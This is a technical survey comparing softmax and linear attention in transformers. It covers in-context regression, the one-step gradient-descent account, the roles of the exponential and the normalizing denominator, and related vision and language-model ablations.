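# What softmax adds to attention that linear attention lacks, and how far the gradient-descent account extends to nonlinear tasks

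## In-context regression and the two forms of attention

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Its characteristic part, the attention layer, updates each token by adding a weighted combination of the other tokens to it. The layer computes the weights by comparing tokens, so they vary with the input even though the layer's parameters are fixed. In-context learning is when a transformer predicts the answer for a new input from examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. For example, given five English words with their French translations and then a sixth English word, it can respond with the French for the sixth.

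In-context learning is hard to study in language because nobody can specify exactly what the task is or what the best possible answer would be. Many theorists have instead studied regression, where both are known, and they have often simplified the attention layer too. Standard attention passes its comparison scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the sum of the exponentials. Linear attention omits that function. With this simplification, one layer can compute one step of gradient descent, the usual method of fitting a model by moving its parameters in the direction that most reduces the error. It is not obvious how much of this result holds for standard transformers, which use softmax.

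### The regression setup

The format comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. A prompt contains $n$ context examples, the pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, followed by a query $x$. The labels come from a hidden function $f$, with $y_i=f(x_i)$, and the network has to output $f(x)$. In their linear experiments, they drew inputs with $d=20$ coordinates and a weight vector $w$ independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, and set $y_i=w\cdot x_i$. They compared the trained network with three simpler methods: least squares, which is optimal here; an average over the labels of the nearest neighbours; and a crude estimator that averages the vectors $y_i x_i$ and uses the result as an estimate of $w$. The crude estimator is important because it is gradient descent stopped after one step.

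Each training prompt comes with a fresh $w$. The network therefore cannot store the answer in its parameters, and what it can store is a procedure for turning pairs into predictions, tuned to the distribution of tasks. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat y - f(x))^2\big],$$

where $\hat y$ is the network's prediction and the average runs over functions, context inputs and queries. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, generated a new batch of tasks at every optimisation step, so their networks never met the same task twice.

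Most of the theory represents a prompt as a matrix with one token per column. Each context example's column holds the input $x_i$ with its label $y_i$ underneath. The last column holds the query $x$ with a zero in place of its label, and the layer writes its prediction there. Real text does not come with each input and its label in the same token. von Oswald and colleagues showed that an earlier attention layer can build these combined tokens by copying each label next to its input, but they could not get this to train with linear attention in the copying layer and had to restore the softmax there.

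### Softmax attention and linear attention

An attention layer has three weight matrices. It multiplies each context token by the key matrix and the query token by the query matrix, and the inner product of the two results is the score. The value matrix then determines what each context token contributes to the output. In the regression setting it is common to restrict these matrices so that the scores compare inputs only and the values carry labels only. With that restriction the score of context example $i$ is

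$$s_i = x_i^\top M x,$$

where $M$ is a $d\times d$ matrix, the product of the key and query weights on the input coordinates. If $M$ is the identity, the score is the plain inner product $x_i\cdot x$. That case is less artificial than it sounds: Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, point to evidence that in trained vision transformers with ordinary softmax attention, the product of key and query weights comes close to a multiple of the identity.

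Softmax attention predicts an average of the labels,

$$\hat y_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n \exp(s_j)}\,y_i ,$$

up to a constant factor that the value matrix may supply. Linear attention predicts

$$\hat y_{\text{lin}}=c\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,y_i ,$$

with $c$ a fixed number. Neither sum includes the query token itself. Many papers choose $c$ proportional to $1/n$, and this can confuse, because it looks like normalization. It isn't the kind that softmax performs. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every query, whereas the denominator $\sum_j\exp(s_j)$ depends on where the query lies relative to all the context inputs.

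von Oswald and colleagues call dropping the softmax their "first (and only) departure" from the standard layer. On paper it is one departure. But two operations disappear together: the exponential, which acts on each score separately, and the denominator, which ties all the scores to one another. It is possible to remove one and keep the other. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) evaluates "exponential attention", which keeps the exponentials and omits the denominator, as a model in its own right. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, analyse a layer that replaces negative scores with zero (the ReLU function) and again has no denominator. So a bare comparison of softmax with linear attention, however careful, cannot tell anyone which of the two operations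 made the difference.

### One step of gradient descent

Suppose someone wants to fit a linear model $w\cdot x$ to the context examples by least squares. The error to reduce is

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2,$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i .$$

Start from $w=0$. The model then predicts zero everywhere, each bracket reduces to $-y_i$, and one step with step size $\eta$ gives

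$$w_1=-\eta\,\nabla L(0)=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i .$$

The prediction of this one-step model at the query is

$$w_1\cdot x=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i\cdot x),$$

which is linear attention with $M$ equal to the identity and $c=\eta/n$. No approximation enters anywhere. If the step first multiplies the gradient by a symmetric matrix $A$, a preconditioner, which stretches the step in some directions and shrinks it in others, then $A$ takes the place of $M$.

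Von Oswald and colleagues developed this construction from earlier work on attention without softmax. Their version also covers nonzero initial weights and multiple steps. A gradient step changes the prediction at $x_i$ by some amount. Subtracting that amount from the label $y_i$ and leaving the weights unchanged produces exactly the same errors. An attention layer can do this subtraction on every token at once, leaving in each label slot the part of the label not yet fitted. Each later layer can then take another step on the residuals from the layer before it.

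To test whether training makes a layer do this, the same group trained a single linear attention layer on random ten-dimensional regression tasks and compared it with one gradient step whose step size they had tuned over 10,000 tasks. The two had the same loss and nearly identical predictions. After rescaling, the learned weights visibly matched the constructed ones. The layer and the gradient step also behaved alike on inputs larger than any in training, where both got worse. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs between steps.

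A single head of softmax attention did worse than one gradient step on the same tasks. Adding a second head helped a great deal, but the layer still had difficulty matching the loss of gradient descent. Linear attention is therefore better suited to linear regression and easier to analyse, but softmax's score on that task is a poor guide to what softmax is for.

### What training a linear layer produces

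Three papers from the summer of 2023 proved the match that experiments had found, all assuming Gaussian inputs. Ahn and colleagues characterised a global minimum of the training loss for one layer of linear attention. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) did the same for noisy labels and some nonlinear tasks. Zhang and colleagues proved that training reaches the minimum. In each case the optimum is one gradient step, with a preconditioner when the inputs vary more in some directions than in others.

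| Work | Context inputs | Task | Result for one linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | Gaussian, covariance $\Sigma$ | $w$ standard Gaussian, no noise | A global minimum is one step preconditioned by $\big[(1+\tfrac1n)\Sigma+\tfrac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{n}I\big]^{-1}$ |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Standard Gaussian | $w$ standard Gaussian, Gaussian noise | Every global minimum computes one plain step |
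| Mahankali and colleagues | Gaussian, covariance $\Sigma$ | $w$ Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, Gaussian noise | One step preconditioned by $\Sigma^{-1}$ |
| Mahankali and colleagues | Standard Gaussian | Nonlinear $f$, Gaussian noise; rotating the inputs or flipping the sign of $f$ leaves the distribution of tasks unchanged | Still one plain step for linear regression |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gaussian, covariance $\Sigma$ | $w$ standard Gaussian, no noise | Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, from a small and specially structured starting point, reaches the preconditioned step in the first row |

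The preconditioner is needed because a plain gradient step gives the wrong answer when $\Sigma$ is not the identity. With many noiseless examples, $\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i$ approaches $\Sigma w$ rather than $w$, and multiplying by roughly $\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects this. The layer learns the correction during training and stores it in its weights, rather than estimating $\Sigma$ from each prompt. Zhang and colleagues proved that the trained layer handles new weight vectors and noisy labels but, because this correction is fixed, fails when the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs.

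One step of gradient descent is the best regression method this layer can implement, but better methods exist. In the noisy Gaussian case, the Bayes-optimal predictor is ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which requires inverting a matrix built from the context inputs. But one linear layer can only form low-degree polynomials in the context. Mahankali and colleagues rewrote the training loss as the average squared distance between the layer's effective weight vector and the ridge solution, then used the rotational symmetry of the Gaussian to show that $\sum_i y_i x_i$, suitably scaled, is the closest the layer can get to that solution.

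### Three points that linear attention cannot fit

Take two-dimensional inputs and three context examples:

| Context input | Label |
|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0 |
| $(-1,0)$ | 1 |

The label is the square of the first coordinate. The query is $(1,0)$, so the true answer is 1, and the prompt includes this same input with its label.

Linear attention predicts 0. With $M$ equal to the identity, the scores are 1, 0 and −1, and the weighted sum of labels is $1\cdot1+0\cdot0+(-1)\cdot1=0$. Changing $c$ or $M$ doesn't help, since the prediction is $c\,\big(\sum_i y_i x_i\big)^\top M x$ and $\sum_i y_i x_i=(1,0)+(-1,0)=(0,0)$. More steps of gradient descent don't help either, because the zero function is the least-squares linear fit to these points, so the gradient at $w=0$ is zero.

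The layer would fail on this target even without the cancellation. The scores $x_i^\top M x$ are linear in the query, so the prediction is too, and replacing $x$ by $-x$ reverses the prediction's sign. The target is an even function, which has the same value at $x$ and $-x$. If the layer predicts $p$ at $(1,0)$, it must predict $-p$ at $(-1,0)$. The correct answer is 1 at both, so the squared errors add up to $(p-1)^2+(-p-1)^2=2+2p^2$, which is smallest at $p=0$. If the scores may also depend on the labels, the layer can make a nonzero prediction at $(1,0)$, but its prediction at $(-1,0)$ still has the opposite sign.

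Stacking linear attention layers does not solve this problem. When no token attends to the query, each layer multiplies the query's column by a matrix that depends only on the context, so the output is still linear in $x$ after any number of layers. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (2025) shows that, on the nonlinear targets it studies, a transformer made only of linear attention layers cannot beat linear regression, however many layers it has.

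The inputs in this example have no constant coordinate. Adding one to every input would break the sign argument, because it would allow an offset. The function $1-x_{(2)}$, where $x_{(2)}$ is the second coordinate, would then fit all three labels and give the right answer at the query. It would still be the wrong function, because at $(0,-1)$ it predicts 2 and the true value is 0.

An example with three points could be unrepresentative, so it helps to apply Zhang and colleagues' theorem for nonlinear test prompts to the same function. They showed that the trained layer's error approaches that of the best linear predictor as training and test prompts grow long, provided that the inputs are Gaussian with the training covariance. For standard Gaussian inputs and labels equal to the squared first coordinate, the best linear predictor is zero, and its mean squared error is 3. Always guessing the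 average label, 1, would give an error of 2, so in this case the layer does worse than a constant even though it computes the gradient step correctly.

Training linear attention on nonlinear tasks does not let it learn their nonlinear part. One family of tasks that meets the symmetry condition of Mahankali and colleagues has labels equal to plus or minus the square of the input's component along a random direction. Every function in the family is even, so every best linear fit is zero, and their formula for the optimal step size gives $\eta=0$. The best linear attention layer for these tasks therefore ignores its prompt. *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) states the limit for single-index targets, which are functions $g(u)$ of one projection $u$ of the input. When $g$ is expanded in Hermite polynomials, the natural basis for Gaussian inputs, the size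 of its linear part is the average of $u\,g(u)$, and linear attention can learn only that part. For $g(u)=u^2$ the average is zero, so there is no linear part to learn.

### Two meanings of "kernel"

The two main accounts of attention that keep a nonlinearity both rely on a function called a kernel, but the term means something different in each.

A smoothing kernel is any nonnegative function of two points that gives nearby points more weight in an average. A kernel smoother uses it to predict a point's label from the labels around it.

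A reproducing kernel is a symmetric function $k(x,x')$ that equals an inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ between features of its two inputs. Equivalently, the matrix of its values on any finite set of points is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The kernel's values can be negative, and they need not shrink as the distance between the inputs grows.

Many functions satisfy only one of the two definitions. The inner product $x\cdot x'$ is a reproducing kernel, with the input as its own feature vector, but it is not a smoothing kernel because it can be negative. In the example, it gives $(-1,0)$ a weight of −1. A box function that equals 1 when two numbers are within distance 1 of each other, and 0 otherwise, is a smoothing kernel but not a reproducing kernel, because its matrix of values on the points 0, 1 and 2 has determinant −1.

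The exponential $\exp(x\cdot x')$ is both. Its power series

$$\exp(x\cdot x')=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{(x\cdot x')^k}{k!}$$

is a sum of powers of the inner product with positive coefficients. Each power is a reproducing kernel whose features are products of $k$ coordinates, and so the sum is one too. It is also always positive. Whether it favours nearby points takes a little more care, because a long vector can have a large inner product with a distant one. When all inputs have the same length $r$, as they do in the three-point example, $x\cdot x'=r^2-\tfrac12\|x-x'\|^2$, and the exponential falls steadily as the distance grows. With a general matrix in the score, $\exp(x^\top M x')$ keeps the reproducing property if $M$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, which training does not guarantee.

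The literature does not always distinguish the two senses of "kernel". In an appendix, von Oswald and colleagues write the output of a linear attention layer as $\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i,x)$, with $k$ an inner product of learned features, and describe it both as a step of kernelised regression and as nonparametric kernel smoothing. The first description is right, but the second is loose, because such a $k$ can be negative and the sum is not divided by the total weight, so the result need not be an average of the labels. *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context* (Cheng, Chen and Sra, 2023) extends the one-step result from weight vectors to whole functions, which requires a kernel in the reproducing sense.

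## What the denominator does and what the exponential does

Separating the effects of the exponential and the denominator requires comparing four layers. The weights can be the raw scores or their exponentials, and the layer can divide the weighted sum of labels by $n$ or by the sum of the weights. The table below gives each layer's predictions on the three-point example, where the scores are 1, 0 and −1, the labels are 1, 0 and 1, and the correct answer is 1. The second prediction in each cell is for the same example with 10 added to every label, which raises the correct answer to 11.

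| Weights | Divide by $n$ | Divide by the sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0, then 0 (linear attention) | 0/0, then 0/0 |
| Exponentials of the scores | 1.03, then 14.65 | 0.755, then 10.755 (softmax attention) |

Dividing the exponentials by $n$ gives the closest prediction on the original labels, but only by accident. The three exponentials add up to 4.09, so their average is 1.36 rather than 1, and raising every label by 10 raises the prediction by 13.6 instead of 10. Softmax attention's prediction is too low by 0.245 with both the original and the raised labels. Linear attention's prediction doesn't change when the labels are raised, because its three scores add up to zero.

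### What dividing by the sum of the weights guarantees

Let $w_i$ be the weight of context example $i$ before any division, whether a raw score, an exponential or something else. A layer with a denominator predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Dividing the weights by their sum makes them sum to one. Adding a constant $b$ to every label therefore adds $b\sum_i w_i/\sum_j w_j=b$ to the prediction, and if all the labels are equal, the layer reproduces them exactly. Both properties hold for any weights whose sum is not zero. With division by $n$ instead, adding $b$ to every label changes the prediction by $b$ times the average weight, which varies from query to query.

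If the weights are also nonnegative, the prediction is a weighted average of the labels and lies between the smallest and the largest. The denominator alone doesn't guarantee this. Weights of 3 and −2 sum to one, but on labels 1 and 0 they give a prediction of 3.

Any positive factor that all the weights share cancels. Adding $t$ to every score multiplies every exponential by $e^t$, which leaves the output of softmax attention unchanged. Software relies on this when it subtracts the largest score before exponentiating, to keep the numbers in range. But it also means that softmax attention cannot give everything a low weight when nothing in the context is relevant, because lowering all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the weights. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) recounts that Evan Miller pointed to this problem in 2023 and proposed adding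 one to the denominator. The weights can then all go to zero, but they no longer sum to one. With this change, the prediction in the three-point example becomes 0.607, or 8.64 when 10 is added to the labels.

Duplicating the whole context also leaves the output unchanged, since the numerator and denominator both double. The same is true when dividing by the actual number of examples, $n$, but not when dividing by a fixed constant $c$ learned at one prompt length. Softmax and division by $n$ give different results when the extra examples are irrelevant. Suppose the prompt gains three copies of the input $(-10,0)$ with its correct label, 100. Each copy has a score of −10, so its weight is about 0.00005. The output of softmax attention rises from 0.755 to 0.759. Dividing the exponentially weighted sum by $n$ instead gives an output that falls from 1.03 to 0.52, because $n$ doubles while the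 numerator barely changes.

Averaging removes the total weight from the output. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (2024) studies a case where that total matters. Slot attention sorts the tokens of an image into a few slots, roughly one per object. If each slot takes a weighted mean of its tokens, it loses track of what fraction of the image belongs to it. A weighted sum divided by the number of tokens, 16,384 in one of the paper's settings, keeps that information, and the paper finds that it can outperform the mean. This scaled sum also never exceeds the largest token value in magnitude, but only because no weight in slot attention exceeds one, whereas exponential weights have no upper limit.

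### Why a denominator needs positive weights

Dividing by the sum of the scores also causes trouble when the three scores nearly cancel. Moving the query from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.01)$ gives scores of 1, 0.01 and −1. Their sum is 0.01, and dividing by it gives weights of 100, 1 and −100. These still sum to one, so the layer still reproduces constants, but an error of 0.1 in the first label moves the prediction by 10. At the query $(1,-0.01)$, the same error moves it by −10.

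Adding a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator does not make the division safe, because a negative sum $S$ can cancel it. *Deep Tensor Network* (2023) notes that even when $S$ is positive, the weights total $S/(S+\varepsilon)$ instead of one.

This problem explains much of the design of practical "linear attention", a term that the applied literature uses for a different layer from the one in the theory of in-context regression. The applied version has weights $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)$, where $q$ is the query vector, $k_i$ is the key vector of token $i$, and $\phi$ is a fixed or learned feature map, and it usually divides by their sum. It is called linear because its running time grows linearly with the number of tokens, while that of softmax attention grows quadratically. The growth is linear because $\sum_i \phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)\,y_i$ equals $\phi(q)\cdot\sum_i\phi(k_i)\,y_i$, so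 the layer can compute the sum on the right once and reuse it for every query. Below, "normalized linear attention" means the applied version with its denominator.

Some feature maps, such as random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random projections), approximate the exponential well on average but take both positive and negative values. *Flow-based Spectral Kernel Learning for Nonstationary Attention* (2026) simulated the denominator that random Fourier features produce and found that, with few features, a non-negligible share of its values lay close to zero. The paper therefore uses positive random features, which give up the signed representation but make the division more stable. *SLAY* (2026) measured the denominators of two signed polynomial approximations, TensorSketch and Random Maclaurin, and found a substantial fraction to be negative. When the denominator crosses zero, the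 weights flip sign or become undefined, and the paper reports that this caused invalid gradients and collapsed training. SLAY avoids this failure for every random seed because its own features are positive by construction.

Making the features positive is easy but usually loses information. The simplest method replaces negative coordinates with zero (ReLU). On the three-point example, this gives the weights 1, 0 and 0, and the prediction is exactly right both before the shift (1) and after it (11). At the query $(-1,0)$, however, both coordinates of $\phi(q)$ are zero and the prediction is 0/0 again. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Norm×Direction*, criticise such maps because they erase every interaction in which a coordinate of the query or the key is negative, even when both are negative and therefore agree.

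A gentler alternative is to add one to the cosine of the angle between two vectors, a kernel that *Deep Tensor Network* uses as an illustration. The weights on the example are then 2, 1 and 0, and the prediction is 0.667. No weight can be negative, but a weight is zero when two vectors point in opposite directions, so the denominator would still be zero if every vector in the context pointed opposite to the query.

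Many recurrent models drop the denominator and control the size of the output in other ways, such as gradually decaying old information. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, show that the numerator alone is exactly gradient descent on a simple objective, the negative inner product between the prediction and the target. The running total that the normalized version divides by does not come from that objective. The layer tracks it separately, so the gradient-descent account does not explain the denominator of normalized linear attention.

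### What the exponential adds

The exponential is always positive, so it keeps the denominator safe. Its power series (Taylor series) also brings every power of the score into the numerator of softmax attention:

$$\sum_i e^{s_i}y_i=\sum_i y_i+\sum_i s_i\,y_i+\frac12\sum_i s_i^2\,y_i+\frac16\sum_i s_i^3\,y_i+\dots$$

The first term is the plain sum of the labels. The term in $s_i$ is linear attention. Every other term is absent from a linear layer. The denominator expands in the same way, with every $y_i$ replaced by 1, and the three-point example shows how the prediction builds up:

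| Highest power of the score kept | Weighted sum of labels | Sum of weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 3.083 | 4.083 | 0.755 |
| All | 3.086 | 4.086 | 0.755 |

The first-order term contributes nothing here. The first term that improves on the average label is the square of the score, $(x_i\cdot x)^2$, which is an even function of the query and so can fit an even target. The second-order polynomial is also positive for every score, since $1+s+\tfrac12 s^2=\tfrac12\big[(1+s)^2+1\big]$, while $1+s$ is negative for any score below −1.

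The exponential also makes the scale of the scores matter. Multiplying every score by a positive number $\beta$ changes the ratio of example $i$'s weight to example $j$'s to $e^{\beta(s_i-s_j)}$, so a larger $\beta$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores. Physicists would call $1/\beta$ a temperature, and in a kernel smoother it sets the bandwidth, the width of the neighbourhood that the average covers. In the example, softmax attention predicts 0.667 at $\beta=0$, where all weights are equal, then 0.755 at $\beta=1$, 0.883 at $\beta=2$ and 0.993 at $\beta=5$.

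Only softmax, the bottom right cell of the two-by-two table, allows this control. Dividing the exponentials by $n$ gives 49.5 at $\beta=5$, because nothing offsets the growth of the largest weight. In linear attention, $\beta$ scales the output but leaves the relative weights unchanged. When raw scores are divided by their sum, $\beta$ cancels.

### Ablations in language models

Mongaras and Larson took the Taylor series as a way of dismantling softmax attention in real language models. They first rewrote it as a recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time and keeps a running state. In a language model each token has a value vector $v_i$ in place of a label, and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The output at position $t$ is then

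$$o_t=G_t\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}\frac1{m!}\,\big(q_t^{\otimes m}\big)\cdot H_t^{(m)},\qquad H_t^{(m)}=H_{t-1}^{(m)}+\big(k_t^{\otimes m}\big)^{\!\top}v_t .$$

Here $q^{\otimes m}$ lists all products of $m$ coordinates of $q$, and $G_t$ is one over the denominator. Each power of the score has its own state $H^{(m)}$, and linear attention uses only the $m=1$ state. If the query vector has $d$ coordinates, the state for power $m$ has $d^m$ rows. The paper's smaller models had 64 coordinates per attention head, so the second-order state has 4,096 rows and the tenth-order state has about $10^{18}$. The recurrent form is therefore useful for analysis but impractical to implement.

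They trained models with the Llama 2 architecture and about 300 million parameters to predict the next token in sequences of 1,024 tokens, changing only the attention layer. As they added powers of the score, the training loss moved smoothly from that of linear attention to that of softmax attention. With powers up to ten, the difference from softmax attention was negligible.

The number of powers needed, ten here, depends on how large the scores are. At a score of 5, the series up to the tenth power gives 98.6% of the exponential, but at a score of 10 it gives only 58%. The result also depended on using the query and key vectors unchanged. When the models first passed each vector through ReLU or a similar positive map, adding higher powers of the new inner product improved the loss, but it never reached that of softmax, even at the tenth power. With cosine similarity, the higher powers did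 not help. Mongaras and Larson suspect that cosines are too small for their powers to matter, which fits the dependence on score size.

They then kept the exponential and replaced the denominator. One variant multiplied the output by a learned gate, and another rescaled the output vector $\sum_i e^{s_i}v_i$ to a fixed Euclidean norm. They compared both with softmax attention on three large text datasets, The Pile, SlimPajama and FineWeb. The rescaled variant's loss followed that of softmax so closely that they describe the match as precise. The gated variant was slightly worse, and its loss sometimes spiked during training. They plot the losses but don't list final values, so the size of any remaining gap is hard to judge. On FineWeb the pattern held for models with about 2 billion parameters and for sequences of 4,096 tokens, although they cut some of these larger runs short.

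Further variants fill in a rough version of the two-by-two table for language:

| Weights | What replaces the denominator | Result relative to softmax attention |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials | Euclidean norm, root-mean-square norm or layer norm of the output | Equally good |
| Exponentials | Division by the sequence length | Similar loss, unstable training |
| Exponentials | Learned gate | Slightly worse, partly unstable |
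| Inner products after ReLU | Gate, sequence length or Euclidean norm | Significantly worse |

Mongaras and Larson conclude that the essentials of softmax attention are the exponential and some vector norm, and that the choice of norm is unimportant. Taken literally, this conflicts with the exact properties of the denominator. If each value is a single number, as in regression, dividing it by its own norm leaves only its sign, so the rescaled layer cannot reproduce a constant or take an average. On the three-point example, it outputs 1 both before and after 10 is added to the labels.

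The two findings are compatible when the values are vectors. The denominator is a single positive number that divides an attention head's whole output, so it changes the output's length but not its direction. Rescaling the output to a fixed length cancels this number, so a layer that skips the denominator and rescales gives exactly the same output as one that applies full softmax attention and then rescales. The choice of norm hardly matters because all the norms tested remove the overall scale. The experiment shows that these language models can do without the length of the averaged vector, but the average may still be preserved in the vector's direction.

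Suppose each value is the pair $(1,y_i)$. The numerator is then $(\sum_i w_i,\ \sum_i w_i y_i)$, which is $(4.09,\,3.09)$ in the example. Rescaled to length one, it becomes $(0.798,\,0.603)$, and dividing the second entry by the first gives the softmax prediction, 0.755. A later layer that could approximate this division would recover the softmax prediction. The one-layer regression models in the theory have scalar labels and no later layer, so this method cannot replace their denominator.

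Other work on language models disagrees about whether the sum is needed. *ReGLA* (2025) notes that several studies removed it from normalized linear attention without losing performance. *ReGLA*'s own experiments still needed a separate normalization layer, and the paper conjectures that without one the output's variance depends on the length of the input. *LAWCAT* (Liu, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping the sum was critical for stable training and final performance. Its task was different, because it converted pretrained softmax transformers into linear-attention models and first trained each new layer to match the original layer's output in squared error. That objective penalises errors in the output vector's length as well as its direction, which may be why the exact denominator mattered in that work.

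### The length of the query vector

The denominator cancels any factor that all the unnormalized weights share. In softmax attention, adding the same constant to every score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the denominator removes the shift and little is lost. Normalized linear attention loses the length of $\phi(q)$ instead, so a longer $\phi(q)$ cannot make the layer focus more sharply.

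Fan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention*, derive the difference by comparing two keys. Suppose softmax attention gives one key $p$ times the weight of another, with $p>1$. Making the query vector $a$ times longer multiplies all scores by $a$, and the ratio becomes $p^a$. If one key has twice the weight of another, a query three times as long gives it eight times the weight. In normalized linear attention the ratio is

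$$\frac{\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)}{\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_j)},$$

and the length of $\phi(q)$ cancels. If the feature map is homogeneous, meaning that $\phi(aq)$ is a positive multiple of $\phi(q)$, as with ReLU, then the length of $q$ has no effect on the weights at all. *Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) states this as a proposition and concludes that such a layer cannot concentrate its attention even when the query is highly confident. Its remedy is to apply softmax across attention heads, so that a long query vector selects a single head.

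In softmax attention, more length always means more focus. The entropy of the weights, which is highest when all are equal and zero when one token has all the weight, changes with the score scale $\beta$ at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta}=-\beta\,\operatorname{Var}(s),$$

where the variance of the scores is taken under the attention weights. It falls for every positive $\beta$ unless all scores are equal. Meng and colleagues prove the weaker statement that a sufficiently long query has lower entropy than the original one. For normalized linear attention they bound the change in entropy. The bound is zero for ReLU, but for other maps it can be large. With $\phi(q)=\exp(q)$, taken coordinate by coordinate, lengthening $q$ changes the direction of $\phi(q)$ and so can change the weights. It need not concentrate them on one token, however. The strict claim that linear attention ignores the query's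 length holds only for homogeneous feature maps.

To test whether this matters, Fan and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, DeiT-T, to classify ImageNet images into 1,000 categories. Each image patch is a token with its own query vector. The model reached 72.2% accuracy with softmax attention, 70.0% when every query vector was rescaled to length one before the softmax, and 69.8% when linear attention replaced softmax. Removing only the query's length therefore lowered accuracy almost as much as removing softmax. It also made the attention maps smoother, so that they resembled those of linear attention. These results suggest that the two models fail for the same reason, but similar accuracy does not prove it.

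Restoring the query's length helps linear attention, though by less than the DeiT-T result might suggest. Meng and colleagues raise each coordinate of the query's direction to a power that grows with its length. In a larger vision model, Swin-T, their baseline with a fixed power scored 82.1%. A feature map that preserves information about negative coordinates raised the score to 82.5%, and the length-dependent power raised it to 82.9%. The baseline already outscored ordinary Swin-T with softmax, which reached 81.2%, so a layer can do well on this benchmark without using the query's length. In language models with 340 million parameters, their feature map raised average accuracy on common-sense questions from 43.6% to 44.3% for DeltaNet and from 44.3% to 44.8% for Gated DeltaNet, both linear architectures.

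### Different queries with identical weights

If length cancels, two query vectors that differ only in length receive the same weights and therefore the same output, whatever the labels are. Han, Pu and colleagues (2024) made this central to their explanation of the gap between the two kinds of attention in *Bridging the Divide*. They proved that softmax attention maps query vectors to weights injectively, meaning that different queries always receive different weights, when the keys do not all lie in one hyperplane.

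To prove this, suppose the query vectors $p$ and $q$ give the same weights. The logarithms of the weights are then equal too, so $p\cdot k_i$ and $q\cdot k_i$ differ only by the difference between the logarithms of the two denominators, which is the same for every key. So $(p-q)\cdot k_i$ has the same value for every $i$. If $p$ and $q$ were different, all the keys would lie in one hyperplane, which the assumption rules out.

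Han and colleagues proved that normalized linear attention, unlike softmax attention, always gives some pair of different queries the same weights if $\phi$ is continuous and maps $d$ coordinates to $d$ coordinates. Only the direction of $\phi(q)$ affects the weights, and directions in $d$ dimensions have one fewer degree of freedom than vectors, so a continuous map must send some different queries to the same direction. The result can fail if $\phi$ adds a coordinate. For example, under Han and colleagues' condition on the keys, $\phi(x)=(1,x)$ gives different queries different weights, because $(1,p)$ and $(1,q)$ point in the same direction only if $p=q$. However, this map can produce negative weights, so the denominator can be zero.

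Han and colleagues looked for such collisions in trained DeiT-T models. They counted two queries as confused if their weight vectors differed by less than 0.001 in Euclidean norm. With softmax attention, almost no image had any confused pairs, while with linear attention, a large number of images had more than 32. Part of this contrast may reflect smoothness, because when weights are spread evenly over many tokens, both the weights and the differences between them are small. Han and colleagues also forced collisions on softmax attention by passing the query through a map that sends many vectors to the same one. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.6% with a map that discards length and negative coordinates, and to 69.9% with one that causes worse confusion. Fan and colleagues' test discarded only the length, yet gave 70.0%, lower than the 70.6% from discarding both, so a difference of half a point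 between such runs is weak evidence.

To repair linear attention, Han and colleagues replaced division by subtraction. With $w_i=\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)$ and $\bar w$ the average of the $w_i$, their weights are

$$a_i=\frac1n+(w_i-\bar w).$$

These sum to one, as softmax weights do, but no factor cancels and no denominator can approach zero. Accuracy on Swin-T changed most for the feature maps that allow negative weights:

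| Feature map | Division by the sum | Subtraction of the average |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| ReLU after a linear map and offset | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Leaky ReLU (keeps small negative values) | 1.5% | 79.8% |
| Identity | 0.2% | 80.2% |

With a thousand categories, 0.2% is close to guessing. Han and colleagues attribute this collapse to extreme confusion, since the identity map gives the same weights to $q$ and $-q$. But ReLU gives the same weights to a query and all its positive multiples, and it still reaches 77.3%. A denominator that passes through zero, the failure that *SLAY* measured directly, is a more plausible cause of such a sudden drop.

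The identity row also has a direct bearing on in-context regression. With $w_i=x_i\cdot x$ and $\bar y$ for the average label, the subtractive layer predicts

$$\hat y=\bar y+\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

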